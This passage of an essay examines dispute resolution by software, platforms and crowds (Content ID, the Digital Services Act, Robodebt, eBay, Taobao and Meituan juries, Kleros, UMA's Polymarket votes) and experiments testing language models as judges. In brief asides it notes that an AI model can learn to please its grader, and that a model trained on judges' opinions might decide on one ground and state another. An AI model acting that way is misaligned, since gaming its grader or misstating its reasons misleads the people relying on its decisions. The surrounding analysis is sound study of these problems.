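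Another judge soon limited how much tribunal members must do unasked. In *Amimer v. Mills*, also from 2024, a homeowner had refused to let a contractor's expert inspect a repaired ceiling. The contractor complained that the tribunal should have ordered an inspection, but he had never asked for one. The judge held that the tribunal had no duty to order one without a request, partly because such a duty would conflict with its mandate to be quick and informal. It's hard to say exactly when a self-represented person's failure to ask should count against them, so the duty to act unasked will be hard to write into software.

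### Content ID, where the claimant answers first

On YouTube, a dispute over an automated decision goes first to the party who benefited from the decision. Content ID, YouTube's copyright-matching system, compares uploaded videos with reference files from rights holders. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or track its audience. If the uploader disputes the claim, the rights holder has 30 days to release or uphold it. If the rights holder doesn't respond, the claim expires.

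An uploader whose dispute fails can usually appeal. But the rights holder can then formally ask YouTube to remove the video, which may lead to a copyright strike, and three strikes can end the channel. A teacher who is fairly sure she may use a ten-second clip might sensibly let a record company keep the advertising money rather than risk her channel.

YouTube's copyright transparency report for the first half of 2021 counted about 722 million Content ID claims. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, or roughly 0.5%, and YouTube resolved 60% of the disputes in the uploader's favour. About 2.2 million claims therefore failed, or 0.3% of the total. That is close to the lowest error rate these figures allow, and it assumes that almost every uploader with a good case disputed the claim. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones, 433 million claims would have been wrong. The true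 number is probably far lower, because uploaders have more reason to dispute bad claims than good ones, but it can't be calculated from the report.

The 60% success rate also needs careful reading, because a dispute succeeds whether the rights holder reviews the video and admits a mistake or never opens the message. Some of the 40% that failed may have been valid, since the rights holders who rejected them had money at stake and were less well placed to judge than an independent reviewer would be.

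### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which also requires statements of reasons, lets users contest what a platform decides about their posts and accounts. Under Article 20, all but the smallest online platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. A platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and platforms may not decide them solely by automated means.

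The rule brings in a human once somebody has objected, much as e-Court did with its arbitrators. Staff could not read billions of moderation decisions, but they can read the fraction that people contest. As with any human sign-off, whether this helps depends on things such as how much time staff have for each complaint.

Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Its decisions don't bind the platform. The body must charge users nothing or only a nominal fee, and if it decides for the user, the platform must pay the body's fees. This solves the cost problem that keeps people away from British Columbia's Supreme Court. But because users choose which body to approach, a body that often finds in their favour may attract more business. Bauw suspected e-Court of the opposite bias, towards creditors, because they chose it.

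Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, began taking disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube in late 2024. If a platform doesn't send the disputed post, the centre can issue a default decision in the user's favor. These decisions put useful pressure on platforms to cooperate, but they can't show that the platform was wrong to remove the post.

Suppose a body of this kind issues 1,000 decisions. It finds for the user in 500 of them because the platform sent nothing. It examines the posts in the other 500 and disagrees with the platform about 250. Users win 750 decisions, or 75%, but the reversal rate on the merits is 50%. Even the 50% may mislead if platforms are more likely to send in posts when they expect to win. Readers need separate figures for default decisions and for disputes that the body examined.

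### The rulings that left Robodebt unchanged

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, appeals helped only the people who brought them. Welfare recipients could challenge a debt in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From March 2017, one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, held in several cases that the department couldn't establish a debt by averaging annual income over fortnights. Other members also set aside debts calculated this way.

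These rulings came from the tribunal's first tier, which did not publish its social security decisions. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which did publish, but it let the rulings stand and kept using the formula. A recipient in Perth therefore had no way of knowing that someone in Sydney had already won with the same argument. The government didn't accept that argument in court until November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

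Whatever its motives, the department had little to gain from an appeal. It lost only one debt by accepting a defeat, but losing in public would have endangered every debt based on averaging. Cancelling a debt could also avoid a public loss. In 2019, a nurse named Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. The government made its concession only in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

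People with invalid debts appealed to the tribunal and won, but appeals could not help the hundreds of thousands of people who paid or never replied. Someone who looked only at the tribunal's outcomes might have missed this and thought the safeguard was working.

### From one reversal to a corrected rule

When software applies a faulty rule, the same mistake affects everyone in the same position. Suppose a formula wrongly charges 10,000 people and 300 of them appeal. If all 300 win and the agency corrects only their files, the other 9,700 people still owe money, even though the agency has lost 300 appeals over the same rule. But a programmer could probably find the other files with one database search, which would be impossible if 10,000 caseworkers had each made a different mistake.

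Somebody first has to notice that the reversals have the same cause. An agency that records only "appeal allowed" can't distinguish 300 people who won because they found old payslips from 300 who won because they showed that the formula was unlawful. It would need to record the reason for each reversal and the rule or software version that produced the original decision.

Other people also need to be able to read the ruling. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended publishing first-tier decisions that reached significant conclusions of law or affected welfare policy, and said the department should have a system for identifying them. The agency then needs a deadline for either appealing such a ruling or applying it to everyone, so that it can't keep losing individual cases and carry on as before. It also has to reopen old cases, because changing the formula only for new ones would leave the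 people it has already charged still paying.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal has some of these mechanisms. It publishes most of its final decisions and summarises court rulings against it in its annual report. Members meet every two weeks to discuss case law, and in the year of the Matthews ruling they had training on oral hearings and judicial review. However, the tribunal did not amend its standard rules that year, including the one telling parties to request an oral hearing. If the company's count was right, members had also used the stock wording in hundreds of other cases. The wording was probably harmless in most of them, because nobody was accusing anyone of forgery, but the tribunal could search for the cases where it did harm.

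### What more appeals would cost

Making appeals easier would correct more mistakes, but it would also create some, because appeal judges are sometimes wrong. Suppose each of the 10,000 decisions in Courts A and B is reconsidered. In a complete rehearing, the new judge reaches the wrong result 5% of the time. A deferential reviewer, who reverses only decisions that seem clearly wrong, overturns 60% of the wrong decisions and 0.5% of the correct ones.

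| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before any review | 2,000 | 200 |
| Wrong after a complete rehearing of every case | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong after a deferential review of every case | 840 | 129 |

Rehearing everything would greatly improve Court A's results, but it would more than double the number of wrong results in Court B, whose original judges were better than the ones checking them. Deferential review suits Court B but leaves too many errors uncorrected in Court A. This is probably the best argument for deference, but it holds only if the first decisions are mostly right. A legislature choosing between the two kinds of review needs to know the original error rate, which it can't get from appeal statistics.

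A second hearing also burdens the person who won the first. A tenant who has proved that her landlord owes her a 900-dollar deposit may have to prove it again a year later, possibly against a landlord who can more easily wait. Rehearings at the Civil Resolution Tribunal would also leave members less time for the backlog of people still waiting for a first decision.

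## Platform dispute systems and paid jurors

People who want software to clear court backlogs often point to eBay, which supposedly settles 60 million disputes a year automatically. Family Law's *Online courts could increase access to justice and reduce court costs* (2015) reported that a working group of the Civil Justice Council in England and Wales used the figure when it proposed a state-run online court. The figure came from somebody in a position to know it, but it is old, and a large share of the disputes it counts were about unpaid auction bids.

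### The 60 million disputes

The figure of more than 60 million disputes a year goes back at least to November 2010, when Colin Rule ran online dispute resolution for eBay and its payment company, PayPal. Rule gave that total in his slides, *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (2010), and said that software alone resolved 90% of the disputes. Other writers repeated the total for years. When Rule, who designed the system, used the total again in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017), the footnote cited a BBC story from the day the Civil Justice Council published its report, although the number had probably started with him.

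The total of 60 million disputes a year should have risen after 2010. Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel (2014), in *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*, wrote that disputes were rising along with transactions, which were growing by about 13% a year. At that rate, 60 million disputes in 2010 would have become 98 million in 2014 and 141 million in 2017. The total also fits badly with another of Rule's figures, that about 1% of purchases cause a problem. Together, the two figures imply 6 billion purchases a year. On sales of $80 billion, the average purchase would then be about $13, but the average dispute was over $100. Perhaps the total included disputes over PayPal payments made on other websites.

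eBay completely automated its unpaid-item process, which handled tens of millions of these disputes each year. A seller reported that the winning bidder hadn't paid. The bidder could pay, show that she had already paid, or ask to cancel. If she didn't respond, or the seller wasn't satisfied, the seller could put a strike on her account, and too many strikes in a short time led to suspension. The seller had normally kept the goods, so the money at stake was eBay's fee, usually 1% or 2% of the price.

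The software carried out the seller's choice without weighing the two sides' stories. YouTube's Content ID similarly lets the rights holder answer a dispute first. Bidders could appeal against a strike, and eBay automatically granted every first appeal without telling them that it did so. First appeals made up 98% of the total, and only the rest reached a member of staff. At least 98% of appeals therefore succeeded, but that rate doesn't show how many strikes were wrong.

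Buyers' complaints about missing or misdescribed goods followed a different route, starting with a questionnaire that identified the problem and the remedy the buyer wanted. Buyer and seller then negotiated through eBay's messaging system. In the version that Del Duca and colleagues described, a buyer could escalate the case after three business days, and eBay's staff would decide within 48 hours whether she got a refund. eBay told the trade site ChannelX, for *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015), that algorithms were also deciding certain cases that met specific criteria.

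The cases "resolved entirely by software" therefore include many that nobody decided. A dispute could end because the parcel turned up, the seller sent a refund or the buyer gave up. Rule reports in the slides that most cases ended amicably, but not how often each of these happened.

### What eBay wanted from its disputes

eBay's designers discussed charging a filing fee, but few people would pay 30 dollars to resolve a 50-dollar dispute. The company therefore paid for most of the system itself and judged the cost against the business it would bring in. According to Rule, eBay's internal analysis found that the savings on customer service, the users it kept and the extra transactions more than justified the expense.

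This aim affected how much people could say. eBay had noticed that an angry first message usually led to an angry exchange, so it didn't let buyers write their own. They chose from a series of options, and the software wrote a polite complaint. Sellers, who had more reason to stay civil, could write freely. This is a clever way to start a negotiation, but it would be a poor way to start a hearing, because a buyer whose problem didn't match the options couldn't explain it at the outset, while the seller could explain their side.

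Some of the changes helped everybody. Many disputes were about who should pay for return shipping, so eBay asked sellers to state their return terms in the listing. Filings of this kind fell by almost 30% in the next quarter.

*Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (Rule, 2013) provides the best-known evidence that good dispute resolution pays. eBay's analysts took buyers who were active in a given month and divided each buyer's spending in the three months after it by their spending in the three months before.

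| Buyers | Later spending as a share of earlier spending |
|---|---|
| Filed no dispute | About 108% |
| Filed a dispute | About 114% |
| Won the dispute outright | About 114% |
| Settled amicably with the seller | About 117% |
| Waited more than six weeks for a result | Less than those who filed no dispute |

Even buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending more than those who had never complained. Rule argues that people who go through a dispute learn they can get help if something goes wrong, which makes them more willing to buy.

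That may be true, but eBay didn't assign disputes at random. People who are starting to buy more have more purchases that can go wrong, so a new customer whose spending was rising anyway would be more likely to file a dispute and to have a high ratio afterwards. Rule found that the effect was much stronger for people filing their first dispute, which fits this explanation as well as his own. The study also left out what happened to sellers.

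The data don't show whether the right person won. If buyers return after a quick decision whether they win or lose, a company that judges its dispute system by their later spending has a strong reason to decide faster and little reason to correct wrong decisions. Rule acknowledged a similar weakness in satisfaction surveys. Users who won were satisfied and users who lost weren't, so eBay could raise its scores by paying out more claims.

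eBay did once design a process to limit this kind of pressure. Car dealers complained that buyers were extorting money from them by threatening bad reviews, so eBay sent these cases to three outside organisations, for a fee of 130 dollars. It assigned the cases in rotation, so that complainants couldn't choose their own judge, as creditors did at e-Court. But Rule also expected the rotation to keep the three honest because none would want its results to be far out of line with the others', which would work only if the other two were right.

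### Shoppers as jurors

Alibaba, the Chinese company that owns the marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, lets its users decide some disputes. It began in 2012 with complaints from merchants who thought Taobao had penalised them unfairly, and added consumer complaints in June 2013, according to *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, an article on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila. The article says Alibaba did this partly to relieve its paid staff.

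By the end of 2018, the jury had handled about 16 million cases. Like eBay's 60 million, this total mixes serious disputes with small ones, such as whether a review was abusive. The best study, Kwan, Yang and Zhang's *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, looks only at disputes in which a buyer wanted money from a seller. It covers all 618,329 of these from June 2016 to February 2018, in which 155,520 jurors cast 6.2 million votes.

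To serve as jurors, Taobao users needed an account at least a year old, a good credit record and a pass on a test. Taobao sent cases to jurors at random, hid the parties' identities and kept the tally secret until the case was over. For most of the period, the first side to get 16 votes won, so a panel could have up to 31 members. From August 2017 to January 2018, seven votes were enough. The median case took 73 minutes with the seven-vote rule, compared with 22 hours with the 16-vote rule and three or four days when Taobao's staff handled disputes.

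About 80% of jurors were buyers, and sellers complained about this. Kwan and colleagues compared how buyers and sellers voted in the same case, and found that sellers were about four percentage points more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. The gap was as large as 23 points among complete beginners, but it almost disappeared with experience. The bias affected the result only when the vote was close. In simulations, it changed at most 2% of outcomes, equivalent to about 12,400 of the disputes in the study.

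Sellers can take some comfort from this, but it doesn't show how often the verdicts were wrong. The researchers had no independent answer to compare the verdicts with, so they could not have detected a prejudice that buyers and sellers shared, such as one against people who write badly.

Requiring 16 votes instead of seven reduced the number of cases that the bias affected by only 4% to 17%, because the extra jurors tended to be beginners. Giving the close cases to experienced jurors would have reduced that number by at least 40%. Kwan and colleagues also found that jurors became more biased after seeing their own side lose cases they thought it should have won, so telling jurors how the majority voted can make them more biased.

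The most active 1% of jurors cast more than 70% of the votes, and half of all votes came from people who had judged roughly 10,000 cases or more. Taobao gave jurors ten experience points for each of these disputes, whether or not they agreed with the majority. Jurors could therefore vote honestly without losing points, but they could also earn points faster by skimming the evidence than by reading it. In *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market*, Lin (2025) reports that major contributors also received money, while Kwan and colleagues describe the jurors as unpaid volunteers.

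The sources also disagree about appeals. Lin describes the verdicts as final under Taobao's rules, but a book extract published by Sixth Tone says the losing side could ask staff to review the verdict. In the data Kwan and colleagues used, fewer than 100 of more than 600,000 cases were marked as appealed, so the right can't have made much difference to most people who lost.

The food delivery company Meituan uses juries when restaurants object to bad reviews. Jurors see the review, the order and the restaurant's defence, then vote on whether the review should stay public. Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* reports that more than 6 million people have registered, most of them students. Jurors need a verified account and a recent purchase, and must get through five practice cases. The majority decides if more than 11 people vote. Meituan decides ties and cases with too few votes. Jurors may get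 coupons but no money.

Chinese law forbids platforms from removing customers' reviews. A law professor told China Youth Daily that the juries also help Meituan by letting it deal with unfair reviews without breaking this law. Many jurors treat the cases mostly as entertainment. *打工人的下班新爱好* (2026), an article in 凤凰周刊, describes young people enjoying cases such as a complaint that a restaurant's rice tasted of rice.

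A platform can also overrule its jurors. On a Chinese marketplace for second-hand commemorative coins, a buyer wanted a refund from a seller named Fan, and a panel of users voted 7 to 1 for Fan. After the buyer complained, the platform reversed the verdict, and it later rewrote its rules to allow such reversals. The Beijing Internet Court held that the platform had broken its own agreement and had to pay Fan the price of the coins, with shipping and interest, according to 快科技's *平台自行推翻评判官7:1评定结果 强制卖家退货退款 法院判了* (2026).

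One Meituan juror, Li Yunyi, told Sixth Tone that she often felt she was guessing what the majority would think instead of using her own judgment. Sixth Tone mentions no penalty for Meituan jurors who vote with the minority, but Kleros jurors who do so lose money.

### Kleros and the price of disagreeing

Kleros has no staff who decide cases and no established company whose reputation would give people reason to trust the result. Anyone can enter the random draw for jurors by buying Kleros's digital tokens and locking some up as a deposit, called a stake. Doubling the stake doubles the chance of being picked. The deposit stops one person from cheaply registering a thousand fake jurors. After the vote, jurors in the minority lose part of their stake to the majority, who also share the fee the parties paid.

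The designers needed a way to punish jurors who vote without reading the case file. The software can't determine which side is right, so it uses agreement with other jurors as a proxy. This means a juror can be punished for voting for what she believes if she expects the others to disagree and they do.

Suppose a juror gains 5 if she votes with the majority and loses 10 if she doesn't. She believes the claimant is right, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the majority will favour the respondent, whichever way she votes.

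- If she votes for the claimant, she can expect 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.
- If she votes for the respondent, she can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.

The juror expects to lose three units more by voting honestly than by voting the other way. She expects to lose money either way, because with these payments a juror breaks even only if she is two-thirds sure how the majority will vote. People who understand this may avoid serving in courts with difficult cases.

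Kleros's designers reply that honesty is the natural focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a choice that people who can't communicate will each make because it seems obvious. When he asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York under those conditions, many chose Grand Central Station. Jurors who can't consult each other also need an obvious answer, and on the designers' account that answer is the truth. A juror who expects the others to vote honestly can then expect to earn money by doing the same.

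Penalizing jurors who vote with the minority is meant to punish laziness. It works well when the evidence is plain, but then the majority would probably have been right without any penalty. It works badly when the truth takes effort to find, because it can punish the only juror who did the reading. Suppose a receipt on page 40 shows that the claimant paid, while the first page suggests that he didn't. A juror on a panel of three has found the receipt, and she thinks each of the other two has a 30% chance of having read that far. If she votes for the claimant, she will be in the majority 51% of the time and can expect to lose 2.35. If she votes against him as though she hadn't seen the receipt, she will be in the majority 91% of the time and can expect to gain 3.65.

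The designers also address this problem through appeals. A party who loses can pay for a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so three become seven and then 15. The final result also determines who gains and loses in the earlier rounds. In the earlier example of the juror who favoured the claimant, if half of all losing parties appeal and a larger panel would find for the claimant 80% of the time, the claimant's overall chance of winning rises from 40% to 60%.

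| Her vote | No appeals | Half of losing parties appeal |
|---|---|---|
| For the claimant, whom she believes | −4 | −1 |
| For the respondent | −1 | −4 |

Appeals can therefore make honesty the better choice, but in this example only if at least a quarter of losing parties appeal. That is a high rate when each round costs more than the last and the dispute may be over 50 dollars. The larger panel must also be better at finding the truth. Its members have the same incentive to guess what others will think, and if they too expect most jurors to stop reading at page one, a bigger panel makes the wrong result more certain.

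### A suit worth 200 million dollars

Polymarket, a prediction market, has been the largest test of this kind of incentive. Its users trade shares that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Polymarket mostly leaves the decision about what happened to UMA, a blockchain service. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it in time. If someone does and the dispute continues, people who have staked UMA's tokens vote in secret. Each token counts as one vote, and voters on the losing side forfeit about 0.1% of their stake to the winners.

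In March 2025, UMA's voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, settling a Polymarket market with about 7 million dollars of trading. The two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April, after the market's deadline. According to press reports, one holder cast about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the vote, from three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds.

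Some traders accused the large holder of manipulating the vote to win a bet. Others thought UMA's regular voters had gone along with the answer they expected to win, to avoid the penalty. The second explanation is more worrying for the design, because nobody would have had to cheat.

The penalty is also too small to restrain voters who have placed bets. Suppose a voter has staked tokens worth 100,000 dollars and would lose 100 dollars by voting with the minority. If she also has a bet that would pay 10,000 dollars, she can expect to profit from voting for it if her vote raises its chance of winning by more than one percentage point. Someone with a quarter of the votes can expect to raise it by much more. UMA lets every token holder vote on every dispute, whereas Kleros selects jurors at random, which makes it harder for a juror to choose her own case.

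A few months later, UMA's voters had to decide whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit before July. At a NATO summit in June, he wore a black jacket with matching trousers, and several news organisations called the outfit a suit. The market's rules referred to a consensus of credible reporting but didn't define "suit". After repeated challenges, the voters settled on "No". People had traded more than 200 million dollars in the market, but that total counts every resale, so much less money was at stake at the end.

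"No" was a defensible answer. But the vote can't show how many people chose it because the photographs and reports convinced them that he wasn't wearing a suit, and how many because they had noticed which way the large holders were leaning, since both groups cast the same vote and received the same reward.

In August 2025, UMA began to allow only 37 approved accounts, most of them with good records, to propose answers for Polymarket. This should reduce careless proposals, but it didn't change who votes on a disputed answer or what voters gain from voting. Polymarket also began to settle some markets on cryptocurrency prices from automatic data feeds, which is sensible because a price needs no interpretation.

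The wording caused trouble again in January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. People had bet more than $10 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. The rules defined an invasion as an offensive intended to establish control over some of the country's territory, and Polymarket announced that the raid alone didn't qualify. That reading was reasonable, but the company that ran the market made it after the event, while people's money depended on it.

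### Paying for the right answer

People who decide disputes tend to learn to do whatever they are rewarded for. UMA's voters have reason to predict each other's votes, Taobao's jurors to finish cases quickly, and a marketplace's managers to keep buyers spending. They can learn this without being dishonest, as can an AI model that learns to please its grader. The rewarded decision may match the right one in most cases, which makes the problem hard to notice until a difficult case comes up.

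A platform could instead pay jurors for accuracy by mixing in cases that experts have already settled, like the planted errors that would test an arbitrator's attention. Suppose the gain of 5 and loss of 10 applied only to these cases, and jurors couldn't tell which they were. On one of these cases, a juror who was 75% sure that the claimant was right could expect to gain 1.25 by voting for the claimant and to lose 6.25 by voting against. Her expected payment would no longer depend on what the other jurors thought, and finding the receipt on page 40 could now increase it.

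The experts would have to be right, or jurors would learn to copy their mistakes. Some questions also have no settled answer to plant. Polymarket's rule never defined a suit, so no expert could have told UMA's voters whether Zelensky's jacket and trousers counted as one. Polymarket needed to write the definition before it took the first bet.

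## Experiments on machine judges

Researchers who invent a court case can settle in advance what the law requires, which nobody could do for Zelensky's suit. They can then change a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the defendant's manners, and see whether the result changes. Law professors have tested human judges this way for years, and some have now given the same case files to language models.

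### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had already given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. Spamann and Klöhn based the appeal on a real case from the Yugoslavia tribunal, in which a military chief had supplied an allied army that committed war crimes. The legal question was whether someone aids a crime only if the help is "specifically directed" at it. The judges, the students and GPT-4o each had to uphold or reverse the conviction.

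Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Each participant received an earlier appeal ruling that either required specific direction, which supported reversal, or did not, which supported the conviction. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. His conduct after the war shouldn't decide whether he had aided the crimes, although a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence of his intent.

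GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for the model, so GPT-4o worked from its own summary. The shares in the table are calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| Share upholding the conviction | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supported the conviction | 98% | 92% | 65% |
| Precedent supported reversal | 76% | 60% | 86% |
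| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 77% | 56% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 77% | 93% |

GPT-4o and the students were more likely to uphold a conviction when the precedent supported doing so, and the defendant's character made little difference to them. The human judges were much more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and they upheld more convictions when the precedent weighed against doing so.

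GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the judges did, but not very closely. When the precedent supported reversal, it still upheld the conviction about three times out of four. Posner and Saran suspect the model was biased towards upholding convictions, perhaps because it had learned that most appeals fail. The precedent was also only persuasive, so participants were free to reject it.

The judges' figures come from very small groups. The percentages are consistent with four of ten judges upholding the sympathetic man's conviction when the precedent supported it, and five of six upholding it when the precedent didn't. If two of those five had voted the other way, the share would have fallen to half.

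Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict the votes of 25 federal judges, and it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version of the case. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, its reasons mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as no answer to his crimes. They also asked it to decide as a legal realist, someone who believes judges look beyond formal rules to morality and policy. It upheld the conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the rule.

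Sympathy for the defendant made a measurable difference only when GPT-4o assessed the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of as a judge. Posner and Saran call this a step towards human judging. As they describe the result, though, the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the human judges did.

They also repeated the main experiment with other models. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', but they weren't always close to either. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, differed from the students by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges by almost 60.

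### A rule and a standard

A war crimes appeal is unusual, so Posner and Saran used an ordinary car accident for their next experiment, *Silicon Formalism*. A passenger is badly hurt while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she gets all of it, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

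Which state's law applies depends on where the judge sits. Wyoming has a rule that the court applies the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota has a standard, which leaves more to judgment. Its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They always put the accident and the friends' homes in different states, so that Wyoming and South Dakota judges should reach opposite results. They also varied which friend seemed more deserving.

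Sixty-one federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide one of the eight versions of the case, and 52% reached the answer that Klerman and Spamann considered correct. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and reached that answer in all 200 runs. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-5 had learned the answers from the published study. It couldn't identify the source of the materials, and several times it wrongly attributed them to the law professor Cass Sunstein.

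The law required the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but only 31% of the judges applied it. They departed from the law more often under South Dakota's standard, which gave them more discretion. When the standard pointed to Kansas law and the injured passenger was the more deserving party, only 18% of judges applied the cap.

Posner and Saran doubt that all of these departures were errors. Under South Dakota's test, courts also consider where the injury happened and where the parties' relationship was centred, and one judge chose Kansas law because the car rental, the crash and the medical treatment were all there. If the standard allows that answer, the fairest comparison uses only the results under Wyoming's rule. By the paper's estimates, the judges were right about 77% of the time under that rule. GPT-5 still did better, but by 23 percentage points instead of 48.

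### Better judging, or no sense of equity?

The case for the model is that people in the same legal position should get the same result, so a war criminal shouldn't go free because he was polite afterwards. Judges who avoid a damages cap because they think it's unfair also seldom admit it. Most of the written opinions in the car accident experiment left out what the cap would cost the passenger.

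The case against relies on equity, the idea that a judge should soften a rule when applying it strictly would be unjust. Posner and Saran lean towards this view, arguing that GPT-4o decided like the students and that few people think students make better judges than professionals. They say experienced judges have learned when a rule produces results that the public won't accept.

This comparison proves less than it seems to, because a student and a good judge can both be right about a clear point of law. Wise discretion also doesn't easily explain why the judges upheld more convictions when the precedent weighed against doing so, which Posner and Saran call anomalous. The judges' dislike of the damages cap is better evidence for equity, since it fits a recognisable view that injured people should get full compensation.

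The two sides divide in the same way over a study of bail in New York, which *Judge AI* discusses. The law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back for trial. A statistical model predicted this so much better than the judges that using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them also considered public safety and how serious the charge was. One reader may conclude that these judges were breaking the law, and another that they were tempering a statute that let them consider too little.

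If a model were trained to copy the judges' departures along with their written opinions, it would learn to decide on one ground and write down another, since none of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects even to a model that always predicts what a good judge would decide. He argues that its output would come from patterns in legal texts, whereas a valid decision needs a rationale behind it. This objection applies however often the model is right, so accuracy tests can't resolve it.

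Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments includes a case in which the law plainly requires the judge to make an exception. An experiment that did could settle part of the dispute, because the law itself often requires equity. Suppose a court's rules let a judge extend a deadline "for good reason". A good judge would give more time to the woman in hospital from the earlier example, but not to somebody who had been too busy watching football. If the rules allowed no extensions, a judge who follows the law would have to refuse both. A model that refused the woman under both sets of rules would be failing to make an exception that the law requires, while one that gave her more time under both would be ignoring the law.

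### The same case with a different winner

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 questions from real cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, with the randomness setting at zero. When asked exactly the same question again, the models sometimes picked a different winner. According to *Silicon Formalism*, some models did so on up to half of the questions.

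*Silicon Formalism* also summarises experiments by the legal scholar Choi, who found that models are highly sensitive to the wording of a question and often disagree with one another. But different instructions did not change GPT-5's answers in the car accident case. Wording probably matters more when the law is unclear, as it was in the questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used. Choi also objects to treating repeated runs of a model as separate people. Posner and Saran accept this, and compare their method to asking one person the same question many times.

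The choice of model made a large difference even in the car accident case. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored only 50%. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where the friends lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. A court that tested it only for consistency would have given it a perfect score despite these errors.

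In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) ran a larger test on newer models. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Suttle and Lillis then gave the facts and one argument for each side to 20 model judges, which varied in size and in how much time they had to reason.

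In one part of the study, swapping the order of the two parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some of these changes would have happened even without the swap. If a model favours the tenant in nine runs out of ten, two runs picked at random will disagree 18% of the time. The last column of the table gives this expected rate of disagreement for five of the judges, based on how often each gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments. The rate is a range because the unusual answers may be spread across many cases or concentrated in a few.

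| Model acting as judge | Winner changed after the swap | Usual answer without arguments | Disagreement expected between two identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 92% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 93% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 97% | 3–6% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner 3.1 | 24% | 88% | 12–21% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 72% | 28–40% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the swap may have added nothing to the ordinary variation between runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it changed far more results than chance would explain. The small GPT-5 nano was no more consistent than a coin toss, which would have changed the winner half the time. Repeating each trial with the same arguments in the same order would have been a better comparison, since weighing arguments may itself make a model less consistent.

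As a safeguard, a court could run every case in both orders and send it to a human judge if the winner changes. With GPT-5.1, about one in six of these hard cases would go to a human judge, and probably a much smaller share of ordinary ones.

The outcome also depended on which advocate argued each side. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits counted. Instead, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to more than 90% of trials. A judge ought to respond to a better argument, and a good advocate may raise a point that the other side missed. To test whether better arguments explained the gap, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates the arguments that lawyers had made in the real cases. The stronger advocates kept most of their advantage, which suggests that it came partly from presentation.

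The judge models also assessed arguments differently from people. They consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates are an unreliable benchmark, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. Still, a tribunal whose parties mostly represent themselves should worry about an AI judge that favours whoever used the better writing software.

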